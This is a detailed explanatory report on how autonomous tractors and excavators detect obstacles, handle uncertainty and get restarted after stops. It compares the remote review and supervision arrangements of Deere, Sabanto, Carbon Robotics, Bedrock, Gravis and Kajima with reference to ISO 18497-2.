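Dense vegetation is also a problem, because sensors may register it as solid even when a machine could push through it. *Collision-Aware Traversability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles in the Context of Agricultural Robotics* (2024) presents a method that estimates whether the machine can cross each part of the map, using cameras that record several bands of light to help identify living plants. A person could still be standing behind a plant that the method identifies correctly.

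Systems like Grillon's flag anything unfamiliar, so they may reject ground that is new to them but passable. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) makes this criticism of several novelty detectors. Grillon's network had trouble with small shadows in the corn but coped with larger ones that confused several of the other methods.

Deere's remedy is to collect mistakes and retrain on them. Whenever a tractor stopped, the company could label the image and add it to the training data. This should steadily reduce false stops, since every one leaves a record. But a missed obstacle causes no stop, so there may be no image to label unless the tractor hits the obstacle or somebody notices the error.

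### When the network is unsure

The threshold formula assumes that p is correct. A network is well calibrated if obstacles are present in about 1% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 1%. Many networks are overconfident, especially about objects absent from their training data, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how reliable each prediction is.

A machine can estimate its uncertainty by running several slightly different networks on the same image. Suppose half of them are almost certain that a patch is soil and the other half are almost certain that it isn't. Their average is about 50%, but the disagreement shows that they lack training on such patches, and more examples could help. If every network gives 50%, the image itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because of blur, and more training would not settle it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic*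 and the second *aleatoric*.

A farm machine may not have enough memory and time to run many complete networks. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) instead kept one large network fixed and added small sets of adjustable weights. They saved several versions of those weights during a single training run and used them in place of separate networks. They tested the method on labelling every pixel in images of cauliflower in open fields and sweet peppers in a glasshouse. It was competitive with a group of full-sized networks in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, and it needed much less storage and computing time.

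Those tests involved plants rather than people in front of tractors, but the method would still be useful for stopping decisions because it gives software a basis for withholding an answer. *UNCLE-Grasp* (2026) describes a strawberry-picking robot that can decline to pick. Leaves hide part of each berry, so a network fills in the missing shape. The robot runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which produces a range of possible shapes. It attempts the pick only if its grip would hold across that range.

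A picking robot can abstain by skipping one strawberry, but a moving tractor has to stop, so a network that often has low confidence will cause many false stops.

Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, apply a more formal method to weed control. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images to set a threshold for which answers the software keeps as possible, so that the right answer is among them at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. This guarantee is useful because it holds even when the network's own probabilities are wrong. However, new images must resemble the labelled ones, and a change of crop, season or light can break that condition.

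Software can also discard information about its own uncertainty. *LeCropFollow* (2026), on robots that drive beneath a crop canopy, criticizes systems that reduce the sensor data to a few geometric values. A clear path and a failed sensor can then look the same. The paper instead proposes keeping the full map of the network's responses and planning the route from that.

### Predicting failure before it happens

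A machine that stops for an obstacle is reacting to something already in view. Some researchers have tried to predict when a robot is about to fail, so that it can stop or change course beforehand.

In *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022) used a small robot called TerraSentia, which drives between rows of corn. Low leaves often block its camera or lidar. Their network takes the camera image, the lidar readings and a drawing of the robot's planned path. It estimates the probability that the robot will fail at each of the next ten points on that path, up to 1.8 metres ahead. A failure is any state from which the robot can't continue without a person.

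The planned path makes a large difference to the prediction. An open row is safe for a robot about to drive straight but dangerous for one about to turn into the corn, even though the camera image is the same. Earlier networks took steering commands as input instead of a picture of the path, and in one comparison their predictions were nearly the same regardless of what the robot was about to do.

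The researchers collected 4.1 km of driving and kept two separate days for testing. The network's F1 score on the test was 0.645, compared with 0.575 for the best earlier method. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. The researchers then replayed recordings from another 1.3 km of driving, in which people had stepped in 11 times.

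| Method | Ordinary field, 750 m: failures caught | Ordinary field: false alarms | Weedy field, 550 m: failures caught | Weedy field: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lidar rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | More than 40 |
| Cui and colleagues' camera network | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | More than 40 |
| NMFNet, camera and lidar | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| Ji and colleagues' network | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

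All four methods raised an alarm only after three high scores in a row. The camera network caught every failure but raised more than 40 false alarms in the weeds. The new network raised far fewer false alarms but missed one failure. It would still be hard to use for unattended work, because eight false alarms in 550 metres is about one every two minutes at 0.6 metres a second, the robot's speed in the main data set. There were also only 11 real failures, too few to learn much about rare ones.

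Brief blockages caused some of the false alarms. When leaves covered both sensors for a moment, the network had no useful data and tended to predict failure. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a successor that keeps a summary of recent sensor readings. If the row was clear a moment ago, a leaf across the lens doesn't trigger an alarm, but the predicted risk rises the longer the view stays blocked. On nearly the same data, its F1 averaged 0.639 over five training runs, a modest gain over the earlier network's 0.604. The behaviour is sensible, and a tractor could use the same rule when dust briefly blocks its sensors.

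*CUSP* (2026), on off-road driving, raises a more basic objection to this kind of training. The examples of failure come from moments when a person took over or from what happened next, and by then the person had already noticed the danger and decided to act. A network trained on these examples therefore learns to warn late. The useful warning would come when the person first judged it unsafe to go on.

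Tests can hide the same problem if they measure only how well software classifies the current situation. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares models that interpret images and text together, for robots in places such as offices and warehouses. The model that judged current safety best didn't always give the earliest or most useful warning. For a tractor with 3.3 seconds to spare, a slightly less accurate system that warns a second sooner might be better.

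### Obstacle protection under ISO 18497-2

ISO 18497-2:2024, the part of the farm-machinery standard on obstacle protection systems, deals with these errors. It applies when a risk assessment identifies a significant risk of hitting a person or object and the manufacturer relies on such a system to reduce that risk. The final draft requires the design to prevent four kinds of error. ISO lists typical causes, grouping missed and late detections together.

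| Error | Some of the causes ISO lists |
|---|---|
| Missed or late detection | Crop, dust or fog hides the person; low sun or darkness; a colour that matches the background; holes in the ground; other programs slow the processor |
| Wrong class | Dust or rain blurs the edges; poor training; grass or crop that the machine could drive over counts as an obstacle |
| Wrong location | Misaligned or vibrating sensors; errors in satellite positioning; poor calibration |

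Several of these causes don't involve a broken part. A working camera can still miss a person in a brown coat against brown soil. ISO accepts that "no sensing technology" works perfectly in all conditions, so "prevent" can hardly mean "eliminate". ISO suggests combining sensors with different weaknesses, and considers it especially important for both the manufacturer and the operator to know the limitations.

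The manufacturer must also restrict adjustments that would put the protection system outside its defined operational limits. A farmer can choose how sensitive a combine is to weeds, but shouldn't be able to stop a tractor's false alarms by making it less sensitive to people.

Other clauses cover monitoring, faults and failures, labels, and visible and audible signals. Manufacturers must verify the design by the methods in part 4 of the standard. Three annexes give advice on sensor types, warning and hazard zones, and detection performance, but ISO marks them as informative, meaning they are guidance rather than requirements. A buyer therefore can't infer from a tractor's compliance with part 2 what share of people its cameras will detect, or at what distance. Standards for particular machines can set such figures, and they take precedence where they exist.

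Part 2 does not cover forestry, work on public roads, machines built before its publication, or systems fitted to machinery already in use by then. Deere's current kit fits tractors as old as the 2020 model year, so Part 2 may not cover some of the tractors now working alone.

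## What happens after a stop, and who may restart the machine

A tractor should restart quickly if it stopped for a shadow but stay where it is if it stopped for a child. The software or a person, who may be miles away, has to work out which it was.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for driverless road vehicles as a series of states. A stopped vehicle stays stopped until a remote operator either confirms that the reason for the stop has gone or chooses another manoeuvre. If the operator can do neither, perhaps because the network is too poor, the vehicle remains there and a colleague may have to go out to it. The same scheme works for a tractor with small changes.

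| State | What the tractor is doing | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Driving itself along the planned lines | The software or a person stops it |
| Stopped | Standing still | The cause clears, or the tractor sends for help |
| Under review | Standing still while somebody looks at its images | That person approves a restart or a detour, or refuses both |
| Resumed or rerouted | Continuing on its line, or driving around the object | The tractor returns to normal work |
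| Waiting for someone on site | Standing still, for hours if necessary | Somebody arrives, checks the area and restarts it |

After a stop, the machine doesn't have to pass through every state. Wolf and colleagues also add a stage after the restart, in which the vehicle drives itself while the remote operator keeps watching. This is sensible because a mistake in the review is most likely to show in the first few metres.

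### Stops that a person orders

When the software stops the tractor for an obstacle, it has images of the cause, but a person may stop it for a reason no camera recorded, such as a strange noise or a phone call from a neighbour. This is not a problem if the farmer pauses the tractor by phone and later restarts it, but it matters a great deal if somebody else pressed an emergency stop, because the farmer may not know why.

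Sabanto, an American company that sells a self-driving system for existing tractors, provides several ways to stop the tractor. Its support page *Error* describes a red button on the tractor, a handheld kill switch, and a stop command in Mission Control, the company's control software. A supervisor who finds the tractor stopped and doesn't have the kill switch should contact whoever might have it and ask why they used it.

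Sabanto also tells customers to always inspect the tractor and its surroundings in person before resetting an emergency stop. The red button helps enforce this, because somebody has to go to the tractor to release it. But supervisors reset a Mission Control stop in Mission Control, so the inspection then depends on their discipline.

Handheld switches work only within radio range. A datasheet from Clearpath Robotics for one wireless system gives a line-of-sight range of more than 2 km on one radio band and more than 200 metres on another. That suits someone working in the next field, but a farmer in town has to send the stop command over a mobile or satellite network.

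A stop command is also useless if the brakes fail. Deere's Michael Porter said in an interview that the company's autonomous tractors need a redundant braking valve so that they can always stop in an emergency (Kramer, 2025, *The Future of Farming*).

### Deere's three kinds of stop

Zima, the RDO manager, sorts the Deere tractor's "demotions" by what it takes to get the machine moving again.

Stops caused by dust are the mildest and clear on their own. The tractor also stops for water so that it doesn't drive into a swamp. It may then try to work around a puddle or pond, depending on the size.

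When an object blocks the way, the tractor sends five pictures to Blue River. Staff there act as remote reviewers, who look at images from a stopped machine and decide what it may do next but don't drive it. Zima told Kramer that the tractor often then goes around the object, rejoins its line on the other side and carries on. The farmer could be 400 miles (about 640 km) away at the time. If the tractor can't go around the object, somebody has to come to the field.

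A person or a vehicle always brings somebody back to the field. Zima mentioned no exception for a person who has since walked away.

When the tractor meets an object or a person, the farmer's phone shows an alert and an image, so the tractor shouldn't stand unnoticed for half an hour if the farmer is awake. But in *Autonomy will bring flexibility and productivity to farming*, an interview in Deere's own magazine, The Furrow, product manager Brandon Page suggested that farmers could start the tractor at night, go to bed and find extra acres finished in the morning. If a vehicle stops the tractor at one in the morning, the farmer has to get up or lose the rest of the night's work.

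### Who approves a detour

Zima first said that Blue River gives the go-ahead for the tractor's next step. Kramer then summed up the three kinds of stop and described the second differently, saying that the farmer has to use a phone to tell the tractor what to do. Zima didn't correct him, and added that because of the alert, the tractor wouldn't be "waiting for you to make a decision" without the farmer knowing.

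Deere's staff have described a clearer division of labour. In Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Blue River, explained that several people review the images independently before anyone notifies the farmer. If they all agree that it was a false stop, they restart the tractor. The process takes about 23 seconds. If the object is real, the farmer makes a "business decision" about whether to send the tractor around it, leaving a small part of the field unworked, or come out and move it.

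Liefer similarly told Mobility Engineering Technology that year that the farmer approves the detour by phone, then goes back later to remove the object and finish the skipped patch. In 2023, Liefer told Miller that reviewers could clear a false stop without notifying the farmer at the time, and the farmer would get a report of the stops at the end of the job. Porter, too, told AgriNews that farmers can instruct the tractor to go around an obstacle.

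These accounts suggest that the reviewers decide whether an object is really there, and the farmer decides what to do if it is. Zima's first description doesn't fit this rule, because in it Blue River also approves the detour. A Blue River interview with Android Authority doesn't fit either, because in it the farmer restarts the tractor after a false stop.

Deere may have changed the procedure, or some of the speakers may have simplified it. Its more recent public descriptions don't clarify this. On its product page, Deere promises farmers obstacle alerts and live video but doesn't explain who approves a restart. The Deere manager who wrote for TechRadar in 2026 describes the operator responding remotely but doesn't mention the reviewers.

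If the rule is right, the reviewers make the more dangerous of the two decisions. When they clear a stop as false, the tractor drives straight over the place where its cameras seemed to detect something, so a mistake could cause a collision. A detour keeps the tractor away from the object, whatever it is.

### Restarting from live video

Sabanto leaves that decision to the supervisor. Until recently, someone had to go to the field every time one of its tractors stopped for an obstacle. *Obstacle Detection Override* describes a feature, still in beta testing, that lets the supervisor restart the tractor remotely. It requires software version 1.22.3 or later. Sabanto's *vOS 1.20.0* (2026) announces an earlier version dated 8 April, so the feature is probably only months old.

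A supervisor can use live video to resume a paused Sabanto tractor only if obstacle detection caused the pause. The supervisor opens the tractor's page and asks to resume, which starts video from the front camera. The button to continue stays disabled until the video is running. Sabanto asks the supervisor to study the whole scene and leave the tractor paused if an object is still in the path, the view is poor or there is any doubt. Before continuing, the supervisor sees a warning that they are accepting responsibility for telling the tractor it is safe to proceed.

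The system then saves a picture from every active camera and records who approved the restart. For the next 60 seconds, the software ignores the obstacles it had already detected. Sabanto tells the supervisor to keep watching for at least that long.

Unlike Deere's procedure as Zima described it, this one allows a remote restart after a stop for a person or vehicle, once they have moved away. It also requires only the front camera, which may not show someone standing beside a rear wheel or the implement.

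### Watching all the time, and driving from a distance

Carbon Robotics, which makes the laser weeder, has its own staff watch the tractors while they work. The company calls this monitored autonomy. It is a form of supervised autonomy, in which someone has the job of watching and intervening.

Carbon Robotics' staff work at a control centre in Richland, Washington. According to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*, they step in when an unexpected obstacle, such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, stops a tractor. They can also drive the tractor past the obstacle, which Deere's reviewers can't do. Paul Mikesell, Carbon's chief executive, says in The Packer's *Carbon Robotics adds autonomous tractor solution* that the staff learn about farm work first, because people who have spent time in a field are better at judging the size of things on a screen.

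Mikesell argues that this arrangement prevents lost time. He gave GeekWire the example of a tractor that should have worked for eight hours but stopped after 45 minutes because it met a situation it couldn't handle. A farmer returning at the end of the shift would find less than a tenth of the work done. Carbon charges by the hour, at roughly the local wage for a tractor driver, so the customer is in effect paying for someone to prevent that loss.

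Some problems still need a person in the field, because a remote driver can steer around a pipe but can't pick it up. *Monitored Autonomy*, an analysis of Carbon's system in the newsletter Software is Feeding the World, points out that the system depends on very good connectivity and on local people who can go to the tractor when something goes wrong.

Deere has tried to distance itself from this approach. When it presented its second-generation system, Hindman told journalists that the machine was "not augmented" with a teleoperator, Mobility Engineering Tech reported. He acknowledged that the farmer stays connected through a phone, but said the tractor does the job without human intervention.

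Three years earlier, Deere itself had used the word. Tech Brew's *John Deere thinks its self driving tractor can help feed the* (2022) reports that its "tele-operators" checked images from stopped tractors and alerted the farmer if necessary. The Next Web (2022) described them as third-party contractors working in what was essentially a call centre. They may have worked for SparkAI, a New York start-up whose staff resolve cases that software can't. Deere was a customer for a few years before buying the company.

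Wolf and colleagues define *remote assistance* as advising a vehicle that continues to drive itself, for example by identifying an unknown object or approving a manoeuvre. They call it *remote driving* when a person elsewhere directly controls the vehicle's movement. *Remote intervention* falls between the two and includes stopping a vehicle or releasing it to continue after a stop.

Deere's reviewers assist when they identify an object and intervene when they restart the tractor. The tractor therefore relies on human intervention whenever a reviewer clears a stop, although Hindman was right if he meant that nobody drives it remotely. Wolf and colleagues class both remote intervention and remote driving as forms of control in which the person has a safety-critical role.

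During remote assistance, the automated system is still driving the tractor and remains responsible for its movements, including avoiding obstacles. The person at the controls takes on that responsibility during remote driving and has to watch continuously until the automated system takes over again.

| Person | What they see | What they can command | What they are responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
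| Deere's remote reviewer | Five pictures from the stopped tractor | A restart after a false stop; by Zima's account, also a detour | Judging correctly what is there |
| Farmer with a Deere tractor | An alert, an image and live video | A pause; by most accounts, a detour around a real object | Choosing between a detour and a visit |
| Supervisor of a Sabanto tractor | Live video, at least from the front | A restart after an obstacle stop | Confirming that the path is safe |
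| Carbon's control-centre staff | Video from around the tractor | Intervention in the automated work, or direct driving | Watching the work, and controlling the tractor while they drive |
| Somebody in the field | The tractor and the ground around it | An emergency stop; a restart, if authorised | Checking places the cameras may miss |

These are practical responsibilities. Wolf and colleagues leave liability out of their scheme, and a warning in an app doesn't necessarily decide it either.

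### Lost connections and late pictures

A remote reviewer can't help a tractor that has lost its connection. Deere's tractors have 4G modems, and farmers can add a Starlink satellite terminal. The tractor then automatically uses whichever signal is stronger. If both fail while the tractor is waiting for a review, it stays stopped until a signal returns or somebody arrives.

Companies differ on what a tractor should do when it loses its connection while working. Sabanto's *Auto Resume* lists loss of the mobile signal or the positioning correction among the reasons a tractor pauses. If the customer has turned on automatic restarts and the problem clears within 15 seconds, the tractor resumes by itself. If the problem lasts longer, the tractor stays paused and the supervisor gets a notification.

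According to AgXeed's *In which conditions does the connection work well?*, the company's driverless tractors, called AgBots, have a buffer that covers up to 20 minutes without a mobile connection before the task stops. At two metres a second, a machine would travel 2.4 km in that time. The buffer avoids many needless stops in areas with patchy coverage, but a supervisor who relied on the mobile network couldn't stop the machine during that time.

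The Hexagon study that FarmingUK covered recommends machines that process information on board and continue to operate safely when the connection drops. Even with onboard processing, a supervisor still needs to be able to stop a machine whose software has made a mistake.

Short automatic pauses are also dangerous because someone who sees a motionless tractor may walk up to it just as its signal returns and it starts moving again. Sabanto therefore advises people to wait 15 to 30 seconds before approaching, but a passer-by won't have read the instructions. The patent *Remote Operator to Observe and Rectify On-Vehicle Safety Systems* describes a machine that shows one colour of light while it follows its path and another after an obstacle has stopped it. A third colour could mean "may restart by itself", although passers-by would still have to know what it meant.

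Remote driving needs a stricter rule, because a tractor that loses its connection while moving has no driver. Engineers often use a *heartbeat*, a short message that the control station and the vehicle exchange at regular intervals. If the messages no longer arrive, the vehicle stops without having to receive a stop command. The messages also need sequence numbers or time stamps, because otherwise old messages that arrive late could make a lost connection appear to be working.

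Under *UC2_R_4*, a car teleoperation requirement from the VALU3S research project, the connection must close after 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat. A tractor would keep moving for that half-second before it began to brake. The same project's *UC6_TC_6* tests a farm robot by switching off its remote controller, after which the robot must come to a safe stop.

A slow connection can be harder to notice than a dead one. If the video is half a second late, a remote driver sees a tractor moving at 3 mph (4.8 km/h) about 67 cm behind its real position. Laser weeding is done at 2 to 3 mph, but at 12 mph the gap would be four times as large. The driver's command also takes time to reach the tractor. Carbon describes its satellite link as low-latency, and Mikesell credits newer satellite networks with making driverless operation safe, but neither gives a delay figure that a buyer could check.

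A reviewer's pictures may be out of date by the time they approve a restart, because people can move while the tractor is stopped. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, somebody could cover 32 metres during Deere's 23-second review, which is further than the 75 feet (23 metres) around the tractor and implement that Page said the cameras monitor. Reviewers could therefore approve a restart from pictures that don't show a person who has since reached the tractor. The tractor's own cameras would then have to detect that person.

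### Keeping the restart command in the right hands

It makes sense to let anyone near the machine stop it, because a stop command from the wrong person usually only wastes time. The red stop button therefore requires no password. It also makes sense to limit restarts to a few identified people, because a restart command from anyone else could drive a tractor into somebody.

Sabanto does some of this. The company has to enable remote restarts for each customer during the beta test, and the record of who approved each restart makes misuse easier to trace. But a record doesn't stop someone who has stolen the supervisor's phone or password. A safer design would require identification again before each restart and make each approval valid for only one stop and a short time, so that nobody could reuse an old one.

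A control centre is a more attractive target than a single phone because an intruder there might reach many tractors at once. Wolf and colleagues list cyberattacks among the emergencies a control centre has to handle, alongside accidents and medical emergencies. A stolen restart command would be especially dangerous if the tractor accepted it without first checking its own cameras.

Authorised changes can also weaken a machine's protection. After Sabanto's April update, customers whose tractors had radar needed to add it as a component in the software, or the radar would not detect obstacles. A supervisor who didn't know this might approve a restart believing that the radar would catch anything the video missed.

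### When the cameras can't see a person

The argument for remote restarts is that false stops can be common. In the example from the previous section, 36 of every 37 stops were false, and a real obstacle appeared once in ten days. If someone had to visit the field after each stop, nearly all the trips would be wasted, and a farmer could hardly leave the tractor unattended.

If reviewers in that example recognised 99% of the real obstacles, they would wrongly clear one every 1,000 working days per tractor. If they recognised 90%, they would wrongly clear one every 100 days, and a fleet of 100 tractors would have one such restart a day. Many of the obstacles would be branches or rocks, and the tractor might stop again before it hit them, but some could be people.

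Deere's use of several reviewers reduces the risk that a visible person will be overlooked. Suppose each of three reviewers overlooks a visible person 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook the same person only once in 8,000 cases. But extra reviewers don't help when leaves or dust hide the person in every picture, because all the reviewers see the same pictures. If this happens in 1% of the cases that involve a person, the reviewers will miss the person in at least 1% of those cases, however many reviewers Deere employs.

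Live video has the same limitation, though it may show a person who moves. Jackson reports in *Why trust, not novelty, drives automation adoption* that farmers testing driverless tractors from the manufacturer CNH go straight to the front camera to see what the tractor sees. This helps them understand why the tractor stopped. But the video is a weak check on whether the path is clear, because a branch that blocks the camera also blocks the farmer's view.

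Deere requires somebody to return after a stop for a person, but that doesn't solve this problem because the rule applies only if the software or a reviewer recognises the person. Fierce Electronics' *John Deere posed actors in fields to train AI for self-driving tractors* describes how the company worked on recognising people. Training with actors should help the network identify people who are in unusual positions or partly out of view. It can't help with somebody who is completely hidden, and a stop for that person may look like a false stop.

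Porter told Kramer that the farmer has to be in the field to start the tractor. After an obstacle stop, however, people who have never seen the field can restart it after looking at pictures. In one respect this is backwards, because the restart comes just after the cameras have detected something suspicious. But the first start has its own risk, because the farmer has just been standing beside the machine.

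Several precautions would make remote restarts safer. The tractor could sound its horn and wait before it moved, although that wouldn't help an unconscious person or a small child who didn't understand the warning. It could also start slowly. At one metre a second, with the half-second delay and braking rate assumed earlier, it would stop within 75 cm. And it could take a detour even after an apparent false stop, leaving a small patch unworked, as long as the cameras had a clear view of the new path.

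Sabanto's 60-second override needs particular care. At 3 mph, a tractor travels 80 metres in that time. The software ignores only existing detections, so a new obstacle should still stop the tractor. But if the original detection was a person behind a branch, and the supervisor saw only the branch, the override would cancel the warning about the person.

On bare ground or short stubble in clear air, there are few places to hide, so good pictures from all sides are strong evidence that nobody is there. In tall crops, such pictures are much weaker evidence, as are readings from lidar mounted as high as Grillon's. After an unexplained stop in tall crops, somebody should check in person before the tractor moves.

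## Excavators and trucks on active construction sites

An excavator on a building site works among other crews, and several drivers may be waiting for it to load their trucks, whereas a tillage tractor that stops in a stubble field is usually alone.

Each bucket an excavator digs changes the surface that its software has to interpret on the next pass, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Soil can also be hard in one place and soft a few metres away. To deal with this, software from the Swiss company Gravis Robotics monitors engine load and hydraulic resistance, much as a skilled operator judges soil from sound and vibration (中村, *フィジカルAIは、重機にも宿る*, 2026).

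Buried pipes and cables are harder to detect because cameras and lidar capture only the surface. Gravis' tablet shows buried utilities from the site's design file, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). This helps only with utilities that are drawn in the right place. Resistance in the hydraulics might reveal a pipe missing from the file, but only after the bucket has touched it.

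An excavator can also hurt someone while its tracks are still. If it swings at six turns a minute with the bucket eight metres from the machine's centre, the bucket travels at 5 metres a second, almost the top speed of Deere's tillage tractor. The back of the machine swings too, so the excavator can hit someone on any side.

### From the plan to the next bucket

The site manager starts the work by setting a plan. Bedrock Robotics is a San Francisco start-up led by former engineers of the robotaxi company Waymo. Its kit includes lidar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras in a rack on the cab roof, and a computer in the cab, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*.

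Bedrock's engineers trained a model on recorded work instead of writing rules for digging. The model produces a path for the whole machine to follow. Chief executive Boris Sofman told Oitzman (2025, *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone*) that the company was in effect learning to copy the best operators. The contractor Sundt Construction had several of its operators teach the system because each digs differently.

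To load a truck, the excavator takes a scoop from a pile, swings round, empties the bucket into the truck and swings back. The truck driver has to stop in the right place and leave when the truck is full. Meanwhile, the software checks whether the job is progressing. In *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, says the machine will "call home if it gets stuck".

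| Step | What has to go right | Where the machine may need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Levels, boundaries and buried services are correct | The drawing doesn't match the ground |
| Dig | The bucket fills without stalling | Rock or a buried object resists the bucket |
| Swing | The bucket's path is clear | Something stays in the way |
| Load | The truck stands within reach, with its driver inside | The truck is badly placed, or the driver has climbed out |
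| Check | The ground gets closer to the planned shape | Several passes make no difference |
| Move on | The tracks have firm ground | The machine sinks or slips |

The last column is an inference from the work itself. Bedrock has named only broad causes, such as system faults and unexpected terrain.

Checking progress should be easier here than in tillage. An excavator has to dig a specified shape, which lidar can measure, whereas a remote farmer has to judge the work from video. But an excavator can follow the plan and still do damage, for example by cutting a cable that the drawing shows two metres from its true position.

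### The supervised project in Arizona

Bedrock's first large test was at a 130-acre (53-hectare) factory site in Phoenix, where Sundt was preparing the ground. Under human supervision, excavators of 20 to 80 tons moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of rock and earth, loading it into articulated dump trucks driven by people.

Green, the Sundt project manager, told ENR in *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* that Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all, and that the Bedrock machines were about 10% of its "utilization". People in ordinary excavators therefore did most of the digging.

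Sundt chose the job because it was dull. The schedule ran 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and Green told Oitzman that the firm's best operators had no interest in doing it for months. The drivers could follow their usual routine, so the test of loading was realistic. The 65,000 cubic yards moved are less informative about productivity, because neither company published the hours worked, the number of machines or how often a supervisor stepped in.

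At the time, Sofman also said that geofencing, a software boundary that confines the machine, could prevent encounters with people on site. Bedrock later took a different position.

### Empty cabs in Texas and Nevada

In February 2026, Peterson told A3, the American automation trade association, that Bedrock Robotics' system still needed a human supervisor. The company was then validating its detection and collision-avoidance systems. On 17 August, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were working on customers' sites with nobody in the cab.

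It named three projects:

- a water treatment plant in Nevada, with Sundt
- an earthwork site of several million cubic yards in Texas, with Champion Site Prep
- a site of 1.2 million cubic yards (about 920,000 cubic metres), with Zachry Construction

Those volumes are for whole projects, and Bedrock did not say what share its machines handled. The work is mostly early earthmoving, such as clearing, rough cuts and preparation for foundations. Sofman told Construction Dive that the machines work alone only in approved conditions and stop if they detect a fault. He described night work as still in the future.

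Bedrock advertises same-day installation on a contractor's existing machines, but Peterson told Oitzman that for now the company was deploying only new machines, which it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. He expected Bedrock to be running on partners' equipment by the end of the year. In October, Haydon, an Arizona contractor, was deploying the system at a remote site in Texas and planned to test it on trenches and larger excavators.

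According to Bedrock, the excavators need no "operational barriers" and can work beside other equipment. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear. This wording suggests the machine restarts by itself when the person walks away, whereas Deere's tillage tractor waits for somebody to return to the field. The announcement doesn't include a detection distance, a stopping time or the results of the validation that Peterson described in February.

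### Who answers the call

Bedrock Robotics' job advert *Remote Assistance Lead* (March 2026) gives the fullest description of the people who supervise driverless excavators remotely. The advert describes a plan, so current practice may differ. The lead would watch several excavators in real time from a command station, which could be a home office approved by Bedrock. When an excavator can't continue, the lead would examine its camera images, sensor data and logs, clear the fault or drive the machine out of trouble, then return it to autonomous work.

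The job requires at least five years' experience operating heavy equipment. This is sensible because someone freeing an excavator from soft ground by video needs to know how it might tip or sink. The job also involves much more than that of Deere's remote reviewers, who can't drive the tractor.

Bedrock Robotics calls its machines fully autonomous, but if it works as described in its July job advert, *Fleet Operations Regional Manager* (2026), this is supervised autonomy. The site manager still sets the plan, and crews on site still organise access and vehicle movements. Technicians look after the machines, and the advert describes a regional team of typically 8 to 15 technicians covering more than ten states.

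Bedrock planned to have three remote assistance staff by the end of 2026 and nine or more by the middle of 2027. Those figures don't give a ratio of people to machines without the number of excavators. Sofman argued to Construction Dive that spreading machines across the country makes a sudden surge of problems less likely. He was responding to a question about Waymo, after dozens of its cars worsened a San Francisco traffic jam that July. His argument works for local trouble such as a storm, but a faulty software update could stop excavators across the country at once.

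Bedrock should have the data to show how much help its machines need. The March advert requires a report on every remote intervention, with the fault, the machine's state, the remedy and the time it took. The July advert adds weekly figures for uptime, repair time and time between failures. Bedrock's August announcement included none of this data. The company has disclosed that its machines sometimes need help, and roughly why, but not how often they need it or how long they wait for it.

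The July advert also credits Bedrock with the first fully autonomous excavator deployments "in construction". The August headline limits the claim to critical American infrastructure, which is easier to defend because a Swiss contractor had received an excavator for driverless work in April.

### Gravis and the Swiss trench

That excavator was a 22-tonne machine from the Korean brand Develon, fitted with Gravis' control system. KIBAG bought it and put it to work at a former quarry that the company is restoring in Tuggen. Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* reports that at the handover ceremony the cab was empty and nobody was driving by remote control. A technical supervisor oversees the machine. KIBAG can run it this way because the land is private. Swiss rules for autonomous construction machines in public spaces are not yet clear.

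Accounts of the job's size differ. Hub-4 describes a trench 300 metres long, six metres wide and three metres deep, or about 5,400 cubic metres if its sides are vertical. 아시아투데이's *HD현대사이트솔루션, 유럽서 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도* (2026), a Korean report from April, describes a planned excavation a kilometre long, 12 metres wide and also three metres deep, or 36,000 cubic metres. Hub-4's trench may be only the first part of a larger job.

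The promised gains differ too. The Korean report puts average productivity at about 20% above a manned machine's, while Hub-4 mentions a 30% improvement. Both are general figures for the system. KIBAG's site manager praised the excavator's work in Tuggen but gave no measured output. One machine with its own supervisor saves little labour unless the supervisor can do other work at the same time.

Gravis also offers a more gradual route to autonomy. Its Copilot product helps an operator in the cab dig precisely and warns when a person enters the work zone. The same roof-mounted hardware can later run the machine alone. At a Las Vegas trade show in March 2026, an audience volunteer used Copilot to direct a 13-ton Hitachi excavator to dig a trench autonomously. The company has also worked at Manchester Airport and in quarries owned by the cement maker Holcim. Having one person supervise several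 excavators is still an aim, according to 中村.

This approach lets a contractor learn where the software makes mistakes while somebody is aboard to correct them. However, a system that performs well as an assistant may be relying on corrections that the operator makes without noticing, and those corrections stop when the operator leaves.

### Kajima's dam

Kajima, a large Japanese contractor, has the most detailed published staffing figures. It has used automated machines on a large scale since 2020 to build the Naruse Dam in Akita, in northern Japan. The dam is made of CSG, a mixture of cement, sand and gravel. Trucks bring the mixture, bulldozers spread it and vibrating rollers compact it, layer by layer.

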